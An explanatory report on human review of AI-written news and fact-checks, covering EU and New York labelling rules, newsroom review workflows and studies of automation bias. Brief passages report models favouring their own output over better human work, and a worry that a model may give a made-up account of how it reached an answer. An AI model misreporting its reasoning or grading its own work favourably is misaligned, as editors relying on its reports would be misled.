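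The Commission also says that correcting spelling or grammar, having an editorial policy, running an automated check or giving cursory approval is not enough to qualify a text for the exemption. If a second AI system edits an article and a person only checks the grammar, the publisher must label the article. An editor who approves forty summaries without reading them is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but would fail the Commission's test.

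The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change to a text after an editor has approved it. For example, if an editor approves an article in German and software then translates it into Polish and publishes the translation, the German version can appear without a label, but the Polish one needs a label or its own review.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) covers how publishers can show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and signing it is voluntary. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have assessed it as adequate for this purpose. The code leaves the definition of a proper review to the guidelines.

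Under the code, media companies already subject to editorial standards and media regulation or self-regulation may use their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff assigned to review. They must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible. A fact-checking organisation that does not count as a media company under EU law would have to meet these requirements if it signed the code and wanted to use the exemption.

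Signatories do not have to document the review of individual texts. This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork, but it makes the strict definition hard to enforce. A regulator who asks about a particular article may find a sound policy and a responsible editor, but no evidence that anyone read the article. Media companies can rely on their existing procedures, so the exemption also depends on the newsroom codes that CNTI found short on concrete steps.

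Macurova Krizova, who took part in the code's working groups, doubts that the exemption will work well in practice. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told the Reuters Institute, and a journalist who takes one more shortcut can end up with an almost finished article.

### A duty to label, an incentive to review

The AI Act never requires a publisher to review AI text, but text that hasn't been properly reviewed must be labeled. A news site that produces 100 AI summaries a day may label them all and review none, or have an editor review 20 and label the other 80. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) puts the possible fine for breaking this rule at 3% of turnover.

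How strongly this encourages review depends on how much publishers dislike labels. Straight Arrow's *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news* cites a Gallup survey in which more than a third of respondents said they would trust information less if a news outlet disclosed that AI had helped to write it, while only 7% said they would trust it more. A newspaper that depends on its reputation may pay an editor to review its AI-written summaries. A site that earns a fraction of a cent from each visitor probably won't, and may not label them either.

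The incentive could also lead publishers to review texts superficially, since the easiest way to avoid a label is to have an editor click "approve" and call that a review. The guidelines rule this out, but it would be difficult to detect without records of individual checks.

Labels may also confuse readers. According to the European Commission's code, a label discloses that AI was involved and does not indicate whether the text is trustworthy. But because reviewed text is exempt from labelling, a reader who knows the law could reasonably take a label to mean that nobody checked the article. That would be unfair to the BBC, which puts a "How we used AI" label on content that a journalist has approved.

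Publishers must label deepfakes even if an editor has reviewed them. The Act defines deepfakes as realistic AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. A fact-checker could therefore need to label an AI-made illustration but not the reviewed article beside it.

### New York's bill

New York considered requiring human review. According to the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR News Act*, an early version of the Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act would have required an employee with editorial control to review all AI-created news stories, audio and images before publication. The bill would also have required news organisations to tell their journalists how and when they used AI. An older bill, listed in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08451* (2025), would have prohibited newspapers and magazines produced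 or edited with AI "without significant human oversight".

The version of New York's FAIR News Act that the legislature passed on 5 June 2026 does not require human review. The vote was 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The bill requires news media to label content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI. BillTrack50's *NY S08451* (2025) lists penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones.

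The bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration, which in the United States depends on human authorship. It does not offer the European exemption for reviewed text. If an editor checked every fact in an AI-written article and changed nothing, the article would probably still need a label, because the editor had written none of it. An editor who rewrote the same article without checking any facts might have a better claim to the exemption.

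The bill's supporters want to hold newsrooms to promises they have already made. Schleuss compares this to journalists' habit of checking even what their mothers tell them. Senator Patricia Fahy, one of the sponsors, gives an example of the problem. Two days after she introduced the bill, an AI content farm reported that it had become law. A label might have warned readers, but a site that publishes made-up news seems unlikely to comply with a labeling requirement.

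Opponents object to the government telling newsrooms what to print. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that a compulsory label makes a news organisation take a position in a public controversy, and worries that courts could block publication of unlabelled material. This objection is arguably stronger against a duty to review, since the state would regulate how journalists edit as well as what they disclose.

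Diane Kennedy, who heads New York's newspaper publishers' association, objects that an accurate AI-written story would need a label "as though it was lacking in credibility". The European exemption largely avoids this problem, because publishers don't have to label a story they have checked. New York's bill doesn't give publishers that reason to check.

The word "substantially" is also unclear. Hilke Schellman, a journalism professor at New York University, asks whether it would cover research done with AI, or help with grammar. Requiring review of any AI text, however small, would avoid some of these arguments, but it would also cover many trivial uses.

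Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill, which would take effect 60 days after she signed it. In November she vetoed another bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she thought it too broad and feared it might conflict with free-speech protections, partly because it covered artistic work. The news bill is narrower but affects the press more directly. She has also signed a law requiring labels on AI-generated performers in advertisements, so her record does not clearly indicate whether she will sign the news bill.

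## What does a working human-in-the-loop process require?

An organisation that requires a person to approve AI output still has to decide which tasks AI may do, who checks the results, what those people can see and change, and what happens when they miss something. Several newsrooms have worked out parts of such a process, and an invented claim can show how the parts fit together.

Suppose an opposition candidate for mayor says in a televised debate in spring 2026 that burglary in the city has gone up by half since 2020. A local fact-checking organisation has an AI system that finds the claim in the transcript, searches for evidence and proposes the verdict "supported". One of the system's figures is wrong, but correcting it would still leave readers with a misleading picture, because 2020 was an unusual year.

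### Deciding which tasks AI may do

Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper in Røros, Norway, has used AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026, for tasks such as summarising documents, reworking press releases and drafting articles. Vold (2026) explains in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* that the newspaper first asked which model was best. The models made up quotations, mixed up dates and sums, and drew firmer conclusions than the sources justified. These errors appeared where the task was unclear, the model lacked context, or nobody had decided where a person must check. The newspaper therefore shifted its focus to what AI should do, which sources it should receive, and where a mistake would be serious enough that a person must decide.

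The paper settled on a rule that AI never makes an editorial decision. A person makes the final decision on anything that needs journalistic judgement or an assessment of sources, or where an error would have serious consequences. If fixed rules can do a job, the paper prefers them to generative AI. In the burglary case, a spreadsheet can calculate the percentage change and will give the same answer every time.

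Poor suggestions from claim-finding software can waste so much time that people stop looking at them, even though finding claims seems the safest task to hand over, since a poor suggestion harms nobody unless someone publishes it. *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre in North Carolina, learned this from an early experiment. From January 2018, software called ClaimBuster scored each sentence from 0 to 1 on how likely a fact-checker was to want it. During that year's election campaign, the lab emailed national fact-checkers 50 high-scoring statements a day, 25 from CNN transcripts and 25 from political tweets.

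By August, the emails had led to 11 published fact-checks, six of them in the first few weeks. Fact-checkers told the lab that they paid less attention to the emails when they were busy. An editor at PolitiFact estimated that three-quarters of each email was of no interest, and many of the statements came from CNN's own journalists.

In North Carolina, the lab had a journalist review the software's selections before they went to the newsroom. Each day she read the 50 top-scoring tweets by the state's politicians, deleted the irrelevant ones and explained why the others might be worth checking. Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), which the lab's directors wrote, reports that such lists led to many published fact-checks. In September 2019 the lab extended the idea nationwide, hiring a student to pick a claim or two for an email called "Best of the Bot". The first pick was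 a tweet from Joe Biden's campaign saying that the Obama administration had not raided workplaces, which PolitiFact rated "Half True".

The comparison between the two kinds of email is weak evidence, as Adair and colleagues acknowledge. They had only about seven weeks of the North Carolina alerts to study, and the lab's staff also spoke to the fact-checkers there directly. In a more revealing incident from 2018, the software found a good claim, but that was not enough to get anyone to check it. The automated emails had already included a tweet by Kanye West about a Wisconsin company, but the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel checked it only after someone at the lab got in touch.

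Claim-finding software has improved a lot, but people still have limited time to read its suggestions. In the burglary case, the system flags 40 sentences from the debate. A fact-checker picks the one about burglary because crime dominates the campaign and the candidate has repeated the figure in leaflets.

### Matching the review to the likely harm

Checking everything equally carefully would use up time that the most damaging claims need. One possible scheme grades the review by the harm a mistake could do:

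| AI output | What a mistake could do | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Topic labels and search terms | Make an article harder to find | A person checks a sample every week |
| Short version of the newsroom's own article | Misrepresent a story that readers can open in full | The reporter checks it, then an editor |
| Translation of a fact-check | Change the verdict for people who cannot read the original | Someone fluent in both languages reads all of it |
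| Verdict on a named person's claim | Accuse someone wrongly, with a correction that many readers never see | A fact-checker goes through the evidence, and a colleague who knows the subject reads the result |

How much review an item needs also depends on its subject. An AI-written headline on a football report needs less care than one on a criminal trial. Simple rules can sort items, for example by sending anything about health, an election or a named person for full review. Letting the AI system sort its own work would be riskier, since it may misjudge how difficult a claim is.

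Tools that only suggest changes to a journalist's own draft can use a lighter process. VG (2026) describes one called the Buddy Reader, which handles about 400 requests a week. It points out repetition, simplifies language and explains difficult words. A journalist reviews each suggestion before using it, which VG considers especially important for the explanations. If the journalist overlooks a suggestion, the original wording stays, so no damage is done. A tool that writes the whole article needs closer review because any mistake the journalist misses is published.

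The burglary verdict belongs in the last row of the table, as it concerns a named candidate in the middle of an election.

### Letting one model check another

A newsroom can reduce its staff's work by having software check the output first, as VG does with its suggested headlines and search terms. Trattner explains that the cheapest checker goes first and the people who are responsible for the story go last.

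The screening model had a rejection rate of about one in six in October 2026 across the newsrooms that use the system. At that rate, it would stop the suggestions for about 33 of VG's articles a day. The rate does not show how well the screening works, because some of the rejected suggestions may have been fine and some faulty ones may have passed. A newsroom could check this by having a journalist assess a sample of rejected and passed suggestions without knowing which were which.

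Screening works best when the fault is easy to define. When the newspaper Fjell-Ljom asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, it repeatedly produced quotations, although the minutes contained none. Their content was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words. The newspaper reduced the problem by having the model check the quotations in its own answer. Ordinary software could do part of this more reliably by searching the source for the exact wording of each quotation and flagging any it cannot find.

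Models are less trustworthy judges of overall quality. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, tests them on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In the November 2026 round, none of six recent models met the standard for an employee on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A newsroom should therefore be wary of asking a model whether an editor has improved a draft the model wrote.

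Epoch's tasks were not journalism, and a model may be more critical of another company's model than of itself. But even an impartial model can check the wrong thing. In the burglary case, the screening model correctly confirms that the cited news article gives 4,500 burglaries for 2025 and that this is 50% more than the 3,000 recorded in 2020. It therefore passes the verdict without catching its faults.

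### Choosing the people who check

At the Cleveland Plain Dealer and its website, Cleveland.com, reporters can send their notes to an AI rewrite desk instead of writing the story themselves. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the desk began work in January 2026, when the paper hired Joshua Newman as its AI rewrite specialist. Newman uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn the notes into an article. He and the reporter then both check the article, including the quotations, which the paper has found AI is most likely to get wrong.

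The two checks draw on different knowledge. Hannah Drown, one of the reporters, sat at kitchen tables in rural Lorain County and listened to families discuss a plan to convert farmland to industrial use. Drown would notice if the article gave a farmer the wrong opinion, even if the notes were ambiguous. Newman can only compare the article with the notes, but handles AI drafts all day and should therefore learn their usual faults.

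Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, said that errors sometimes came up but none had reached publication. The desk had been running for only about six weeks when she said this, and she could count only errors that somebody had noticed. The paper's editor, Chris Quinn, has suggested giving the rewriting job to reporters straight out of college to teach them what makes a good story. That might well work, but beginners are less likely to recognise an implausible figure, so more would depend on the reporter's check.

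The publisher Mediahuis, which owns about 25 titles in Belgium, neighbouring countries and Ireland, is testing a process in which no reporter gathers the story. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* describes the plan, which the company's head of AI strategy presented in February 2026. AI agents choose stories from a database of official and other sources, write them, find pictures, and check the facts and legal risks. A person then reviews the finished story and publishes it. That person has no notes or memories to compare it with, so a proper check would mean opening the sources and doing much of the reading a reporter would have done.

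Fact-checkers are usually in a similar position, because the claims they assess come from strangers. An organisation can compensate by matching reviewers to subjects. Whoever checks the burglary claim must be able to find and read the police's crime tables, and someone should also know enough about crime in the city to judge whether the comparison is fair. The organisation therefore gives the verdict to a fact-checker and then to its crime correspondent, neither of whom ran the AI system that produced it.

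### What the checker needs to see

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) asked what an automated system must show before a fact-checker can use its answer. They interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents for about an hour each in June and July 2024. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations, and the other two were freelance investigative journalists with a background in fact-checking. The interviewees explained step by step how they chose a recent claim, judged the evidence and reached a verdict, and which tools they used. From their answers, Warren and colleagues drew up a list of what a tool should show at each stage.

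| Stage | What the fact-checker needs to see |
|---|---|
| Finding claims | The keywords the tool searched for, and what made it pick out a claim |
| Retrieving evidence | The search terms, the sources it checked, and why each source is relevant and credible |
| Reaching a verdict | The evidence it used, the steps in its reasoning, and the reasons for any doubt |
| Writing the fact-check | The search terms again, enough detail for readers to repeat the check, and an explanation suited to the verdict and context |

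The interviewees did not need much explanation of claim-finding tools, because a bad suggestion does little harm. For evidence, they wanted the original source, such as a court document, an official dataset or the full recording. Automated systems often rely on news articles or Wikipedia, which are easier to process but may contain someone else's mistake or interpretation. One interviewee said that even if a tool listed its sources, she would click on each one to check that it supported the AI's claim.

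Several interviewees saw little use in a confidence score on its own. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another wanted a tool to give the reason for low confidence, for example that a report came from a scientist who had often had to retract papers. Warren and colleagues recommend that tools identify any information they need but can't find, so that the fact-checker can ask an expert.

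Technical explanations did not help either. One tool came with a link to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which one interviewee thought no journalist would understand. She wanted an explanation that related to her work, such as which tweets the tool had searched, over what period and with which keywords. Seven of the ten interviewees also wanted to know where a tool came from, especially what data its makers had trained it on. A Nigerian journalist had found that transcription tools could not understand his accent.

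They disagreed about whether an explanation has to reflect how the model really works. Three would accept a clear list of clues to show readers, even if the model had reached its answer in another way. Another worried that the model might invent an account of how it reached its answer. It is safest to treat an explanation as a guide to what to check. A link to the right table is useful however the model found it, but a plausible account of the model's reasoning doesn't prove that the answer is correct or that the model reached it that way.

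Ten interviews are enough to compile a list of needs, but they can't show that a tool that meets them all would help people catch more errors. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped ordinary people identify false information but made no difference to journalists. Tools have also changed since 2024, and an AI agent can now easily supply a log of its searches.

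In the burglary case, the links and search terms let the fact-checker find the faults. The fact-checker opens the source for the 2025 figure and finds a local news article from January, which quotes a provisional police count of 4,500. The police have since published a final count of 4,200. Burglary has therefore risen by 40% since 2020, and the fact-checker changes the verdict from "supported" to "exaggerated".

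Every number in the draft is now correct, but the crime correspondent notices that the system searched only for "burglary 2020" and "burglary 2025", the two years in the candidate's comparison. Burglary fell sharply in 2020 because people were at home during lockdowns. The police table lists 4,800 burglaries for 2019, so the latest figure is an eighth lower than before the pandemic.

Using 2019 as the baseline would also be a choice, and it would make the mayor look better. The correspondent therefore adds the figures for every year since 2015 and changes the verdict to "misleading".

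### Giving the checker power to change the result

A reviewer needs the authority to reject a verdict and the means to repair one. If the only options are "approve" and "reject", a reviewer with little time may approve a mostly sound draft despite its faults. *Co-FactChecker* lets users correct the model's reasoning and have it reach a new verdict.

The system responds to each of the expert's comments by deleting a step in the model's written reasoning, correcting a step, or adding general guidance at the end. In the burglary case, the fact-checker's comment would correct the step that gives 4,500 burglaries, and the correspondent's would add an instruction to consider the years before the pandemic.

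The developers offer a mathematical argument for editing the model's reasoning instead of discussing it in a chat. In a chat, a faulty step stays in the text that the model works from, even after someone has pointed it out. Let *L* be the lowest expected error the model can achieve once the faulty step is gone. The developers assume that as long as the step is present and has some influence, the expected error is at least *L* + β, where β is greater than zero. Under this assumption, even good advice in a chat cannot bring the expected error below *L* + β, while deleting the step can bring it down to *L*. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the argument's practical importance depends on how large β is.

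They tested this on 987 claims from four fact-checking websites and on 172 claims from the website Snopes that were neither wholly true nor wholly false. Another AI model played the expert, with access to the published fact-check, so it had the correct answer. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine two measures, how often the system was right when it chose a label and what share of the claims deserving that label it found.

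| | Four websites | Snopes |
|---|---|---|
| Model without feedback | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Feedback in a chat | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Feedback as edits to the reasoning | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The model clearly did better with feedback given as edits than it did alone. But the advantage of edits over chat was within the margin of error on both sets of claims, and it halved when the developers used a larger model. The scores were also low in absolute terms. The model often chose the wrong label even when its adviser had read the answer, so a human expert must be able to overrule the model as well as advise it.

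Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers then tried both methods on 14 claims, giving three rounds of feedback each time. Overall, they preferred editing, which left them with one continuous line of reasoning to read. They rated the practical usefulness of this kind of collaboration at 3.3 out of 5. During chats, the model sometimes failed to retain the claim. With editing, one participant found that the system had misinterpreted a comment and made the wrong changes, and that the reasoning was then hard to correct.

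Participants also complained that the model treated insufficient evidence as sufficient and confused people's own words with a journalist's paraphrase. *Co-FactChecker* does not yet search for more evidence in response to feedback. If it had retrieved only the figures for 2020 and 2025, telling it to consider earlier years would not have produced the earlier figures. The correspondent would still have had to open the police table and rewrite the passage by hand.

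### Signing off, keeping records and correcting mistakes

Once the correspondent has finished, an editor approves the burglary check under their own name. That editor must be free to hold it back, even if the candidate's next debate is an hour away. Some organisations involve more people in the decision. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that everyone on the team has to agree before an article appears, because their different points of view reduce the risk of bias.

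A byline can also make someone accountable, although readers may not learn from it how the article was produced. In Cleveland, stories from the rewrite desk normally carry only the reporter's name. If the reporter did little more than forward a press release, the byline also includes "Advance Local Express Desk". Quinn sees no need for further disclosure, because the paper never disclosed its use of Excel. But unlike Excel, AI can make up quotations, and readers who see a reporter's name will probably assume the reporter wrote the story.

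The organisation should keep the AI system's original output along with the final text. It should also record which version of the model it used, the sources as they were on the day, each change and the reason for it, and who approved the result. For the burglary check, the record would have one entry for a provisional figure taken from a news article and another for a misleading baseline. With enough entries, the organisation can see which errors recur. It can also use the record to answer the candidate's complaint without relying on anyone's memory.

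Mistakes will still get through, and the police may revise their figures again. A correction has to reach every version of the fact-check, including AI translations and summaries, so the record should list all of these versions. If the organisation corrects only the original article, a chatbot that draws on an old summary may keep repeating the error.

The makers of the tool need to hear about mistakes too. During the Duke experiment, Glenn Kessler of The Washington Post was the first to report a technical fault in the emails at least four times, on average within 15 minutes. Later that year, he was too busy to read them every day. When people stop reading a tool's output, its makers lose their most useful critics, so a lack of complaints doesn't mean the tool works well.

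Error reports are most useful when they identify the step that failed. A developer can do little with "wrong verdict on burglary" but can trace "used a provisional figure from a news article when the police had published a final one" to the search step.

The organisation can also turn each mistake into a test. Fjell-Ljom has tried AI on many of its tasks but, as Vold admits, has no systematic tests that it can repeat. It now plans to build fixed sets of journalistic tasks and rerun them after each change to the model, the instructions or the workflow. The burglary claim would make a good test case. The system would pass if it found the final police figure and looked at the years before 2020.

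Such tests matter most when a supplier can change its model without warning. Fjell-Ljom avoids this by running models from the French company Mistral on its own computer, where they stay the same until the newspaper replaces them. This also keeps confidential material in the building. But these models are not always as capable, so the newspaper has to find out which is good enough for each task.

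### Checking for bias across many items

The crime correspondent caught one slanted baseline, but a single case cannot show whether the system accepts them more often from one party than from the other, or whether the mayor's claims about crime ever reach a fact-checker. The organisation has to compare many items to find out.

A newsroom auditing an AI tool that selects claims for fact-checking should start with the sentences the tool discarded. Suppose that over several months the tool flags 60 claims by the mayor's party and 40 by the opposition, all worth checking, and discards 5,000 sentences from each. Staff read 1,000 of the discarded sentences from each party with the speakers' names removed. They find 10 claims worth checking from the mayor's party and 30 from the opposition, which suggests that the tool missed about 50 and 150 in total. The tool therefore found 60 of about 110 claims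 by the mayor's party (55%), but only 40 of about 190 by the opposition (21%). Reading the 2,000 sentences at ten seconds each takes less than six hours.

In the Duke experiment, a journalist or student chose which of the software's finds to pass on, so an audit would have to cover their choices as well as the software's. Auditing the selection matters even more at Mediahuis, where AI agents would decide which stories have public value. The person at the end of the process would see only the stories the agents chose, and would never learn of a protest or council vote they passed over.

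An audit of sources counts how often the system cites each source on each subject. The counts need not be equal, since some sources hold more of the relevant data, as the police do on burglary. But if 50 checks on crime cite the police and none cites a criminologist or a victims' group, a reviewer should find out whether the system searched for them.

Some software examines such choices in individual articles. The Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet has built a "bias detector" that analyses an article's angle, sources and language, as Greger reports in *Dagbladet mottok KI-pris* (2026). Staff had the idea after the newspaper published an article that should not have passed its checks. The tool is meant to make journalists more aware of their choices, and the newspaper stresses that it does not replace their judgement. A newsroom could also look for patterns in a year's results if people first checked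 a sample, because the detector may itself be biased.

Verdicts are harder to compare, because one party may make more false claims. Suppose the organisation checks 12 claims about trends from each side in a year, and the system accepts the speaker's choice of baseline without comment in nine claims from the opposition and four from the mayor's party. This is weak evidence of bias, because a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the system treated both sides alike. A better test is to rerun the same 24 claims several times with the parties swapped and see whether the party's name changes how often the system questions a baseline. Editors can test themselves similarly by rating old claims with the names removed, although they will recognise some of the speakers.

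To test the tool in each language, the organisation needs claims that people found without it. It could ask speakers of each language to collect 100 claims from local radio and social media, then count how many the tool flags. The recordings should include local accents, since a tool that does well on BBC English may fail on English as spoken in Lagos.

Published newsroom audits of this kind are hard to find, perhaps because they take staff time and may produce embarrassing results. Yet the problems they reveal can be simple to fix. If the system lets too many selective baselines through, the organisation can require it to retrieve at least ten years of figures for every claim about a trend, whichever party made it.

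## Do human reviewers catch AI errors and bias?

People who review AI output catch some of its errors, but the share varies widely: about a third in one experiment and most in another. They tend to do better when they know the subject and when they see the AI's evidence without its verdict. Most of the people tested were online workers or ordinary readers, and the studies of journalists are small, so an editor cannot assume these catch rates hold in the newsroom.

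### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, also occurs with automated systems other than AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks, people in aviation and other monitoring jobs have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong. In fact-checking, an editor might miss a false claim because the software didn't highlight it, or accept a "supported" verdict without noticing that the cited source contradicts the claim.

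Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when a tool is usually right, because checking it feels like a waste of time. Suppose an editor reads 50 AI summaries a day and one in 100 contains an error. On most days the summaries contain no errors, and after a month the editor may well be skimming. Skimming will also seem to work, because the editor won't hear about most of the errors that get through.

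AI's fluent writing also hides the usual signs of error. When a reporter misspells a name or writes a muddled sentence, an editor may wonder what else is wrong with the story, but AI puts a made-up quotation in the same clean prose as a real one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The strength of this bias also seems to vary with the task, the design of the tool and whether people have to answer for the result. The last factor is a reason to have a named editor sign off.

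### Experiments on checking claims with AI

The clearest demonstration in fact-checking is now rather old and used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection people had written to fool one another. Participants saw either the claim alone or the claim with some form of help.

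With no help, participants were right 59% of the time. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73%, and an AI explanation raised it to 74% in less than half the time per claim (one minute instead of two and a half). On these figures the AI explanation looks like the better tool. The picture changes when the claims are divided by whether the AI's explanation reached the right answer:

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
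|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who checked the claims without any help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that they didn't notice a problem. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

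The AI's explanations were correct for 78% of the claims. For every 100 claims, participants would have corrected about eight of the AI's 22 errors, but added about ten by rejecting about 13% of its correct explanations. The person and the AI together were therefore slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

Si and colleagues tried two remedies, but neither was clearly better than the plain Wikipedia passages. Having the AI argue both sides made people more sceptical of its errors, but also of its correct answers. Adding the passages to the explanation took more time and did not significantly improve accuracy. When people recognised that an explanation was wrong, it was most often because it contradicted itself. A more capable model may produce fewer such contradictions, which would make its errors harder to spot.

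DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested readers rather than reviewers. They showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13.

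Fact-checks by people improved readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 percentage points, while the AI's fact-checks made no significant difference. Belief in true headlines the AI had labeled false fell by about 13 points. Belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by nine points, so readers did not treat "unsure" as neutral. The finding of no overall benefit is probably out of date, since the later experiment with Grok and Perplexity found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. The harm from wrong or vague answers is likely to last longer, because it depends on people trusting the tool.

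### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A newer series of experiments used a much better AI checker. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, had online workers judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI checker, which could search the web, judged about 87.7% of them correctly, compared with about 75.1% for individual workers.

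The AI was much less accurate when it had little confidence in its answer. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This selective review worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

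Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of workers different parts of the AI's output for the hard sentences. Search results with quoted evidence raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned them that it might be mistaken. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when workers saw only the evidence and several of them voted on each sentence.

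In a later round, workers from the same pool had become more practised, and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. Professional fact-checkers probably have more in common with these practised workers than with beginners. If so, a tool that shows its verdict first may reduce accuracy most among the experienced checkers a newsroom relies on.

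*Show me the evidence* (2026) is more encouraging about explanations. Its AI picked out relevant parts of the evidence and explained how they led to its verdict or uncertainty. Participants who read these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than participants who got no explanation. Earlier studies had found that general summaries could mislead people, so explanations that stay close to the evidence may make flaws easier to spot. But AI can also quote selectively, which readers would find harder to notice in a long or complicated document.

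The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the original sources, and together the experiments support that preference. The experiments also suggest an easy change to the burglary case. The system could show the fact-checker the police table and hide "supported" until the fact-checker had written down a verdict.

### How people combine AI with their own checks

Given the choice, people don't simply accept the first answer. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension with four tools for checking statistics in an article: an automatic verdict, a chatbot, and two tools that let readers search the data or draw charts themselves. Twenty-two people, most of whom knew data and AI well, used it on an article about the film industry.

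Nine participants usually started with AI and confirmed its answer by hand. Six worked by hand first and used AI as a supplement, and four did both side by side. Many switched methods during the work. One participant stopped using the automatic checker after its first wrong verdict, while others trusted it more once its answers matched their own charts.

The researchers had planted six claims in the article, and could compare 79 verdicts on them. Participants agreed with the researchers 76% of the time and the automatic checker agreed 71% of the time. Almost all of the difficulty came from claims that were not plainly true:

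| Type of claim | Automatic checker correct | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

One misleading claim caused most of the mistakes. Dramas did have the highest average rating in the data, but the article concluded that audiences everywhere prefer serious storytelling. Both the AI and the participants tended to check the statistic, find it correct and accept the claim. Participants were nearly as confident about the claims they called misleading as about those they called true.

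This is a small study with only two misleading claims, but the burglary check nearly went wrong in the same way. Thinh and colleagues also found that participants who struggled with charts fell back on AI tools they trusted less. A few checked one AI tool against another without going back to the data.

### Does adding a person improve on AI alone?

People often fail to improve on the AI they work with. Newsrooms usually ask whether AI helps their staff, which is an easier test to pass. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone,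 by 0.23.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI to it. One set of experiments in the review shows the difference with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
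| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, and that those who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an editor does.

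Most of that AI was not generative. The same researchers have since published a successor that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Its results, drawn from 420 papers, are similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. AI agents selected and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

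In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This favours giving reviewers their own task, such as ringing an expert or judging whether a comparison is fair, over having them repeat what the software has done. The researchers warn that other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

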